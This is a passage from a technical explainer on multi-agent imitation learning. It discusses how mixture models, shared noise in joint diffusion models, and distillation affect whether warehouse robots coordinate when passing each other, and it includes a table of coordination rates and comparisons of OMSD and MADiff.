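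Training is harder because the log doesn't include the value of z for each record. A standard approach is to fit a mixture by alternating between two steps. The first estimates how probable each value of z is for every record, given the whole joint action. The second runs weighted cloning separately for every agent and value of z, multiplying each record's weight by that probability. If it works, the (go, wait) records end up under one value and the (wait, go) records under the other. As with other mixtures, training can stop at a poor solution in which both values represent the same blend of the two modes.

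Sometimes the operator already has the information missing from the log. If the day shift passed on the left and the night shift on the right, adding the shift to each record separates the two conventions. The operator can then tell every robot to follow the day-shift convention at all hours. If robot 7 always went before robot 12, restoring their serial numbers to the log determines the right action for each robot, and ordinary weighted cloning can learn it.

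If there is no such clue in the log, the operator could impose a rule, such as letting the robot with the lower serial number go first, and discard or reverse records that break it. This takes little effort and is easy to check, but someone has to know where conflicts arise, and a rule for crossings won't help with an unrecognised choice elsewhere in the warehouse.

### Generating joint actions, and why distillation can bring the failure back

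For continuous actions, a diffusion or flow model can turn a single draw of random noise into a whole joint action, and it can represent both ways for the two robots to pass each other. Whether the robots coordinate depends on how the model runs.

Suppose each robot runs its own copy of the joint model, draws its own noise and carries out its own part of the result. Robot 1's copy may produce "both left" while robot 2's produces "both right". Because the draws are independent, the team's policy is the product of the marginals, as it would be without a joint model. If the copies instead use the same noise and observations, they produce the same joint action, and the noise acts as a shared signal.

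Distillation trains separate, faster policies to imitate the joint model. If training maximises log-probability, these policies can again at best match the joint model's marginals, which is how MADTKD failed in the penalty XOR game.

Training one-step policies on squared error can be worse still. Suppose the joint model receives two standard normal noise values, z₁ and z₂, and both robots swerve right (+1) if the sum is positive and left (−1) if it is negative. If robot 1's distilled policy receives only z₁, the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average of the joint model's actions over all values of z₂:

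f₁(z₁) = 2Φ(z₁) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard normal. This spreads robot 1's actions evenly between −1 and +1, so it often drives nearly straight ahead. Robot 2 does the same, independently. The table gives the share of attempts in which both robots steer to within 0.3 of the same good action.

| How the robots use the joint model | What they need at run time | Coordinated attempts |
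|---|---|---|
| One computer draws the joint action | Observations sent in and commands sent out at every step | 100% |
| Each robot runs the model with shared noise | The same observations and synchronised noise | 100% |
| Each robot runs the model with its own noise | The same observations | 50% |
| Separate policies distilled by squared error, each with its own noise | Only the robot's own inputs | 4.5% |

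In the last case, distillation causes both failures: each robot averages between the good actions, and the two don't coordinate.

There is less evidence on how joint generative models perform in practice. Qiao and colleagues compared OMSD with MADiff-D, a diffusion method whose agents act separately, but not with its centralised counterpart, MADiff-C. Over nine datasets from small team games, OMSD averaged 126.7 and MADiff-D 68.5. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that MADiff-C can avoid mixing modes, but say that sampling errors can compound in its plans when the data are poor. They also note that centralised planners often need a lot of computation.

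Distilling a joint model into separate policies need not bring the failure back if those policies learn to commit to the same mode. Minimising the reverse divergence to the joint model would encourage this if the divergence compares whole joint actions and each agent responds to its teammates' current policies. A joint Q-function can also help, but only if imitation doesn't hold the agents in different modes, as it did in Qiao and colleagues' one-step game. OMSD avoids that problem by conditioning each agent's diffusion model on the actions that earlier agents' policies currently choose. The resulting simple policies can coordinate without running a diffusion model or sharing noise.
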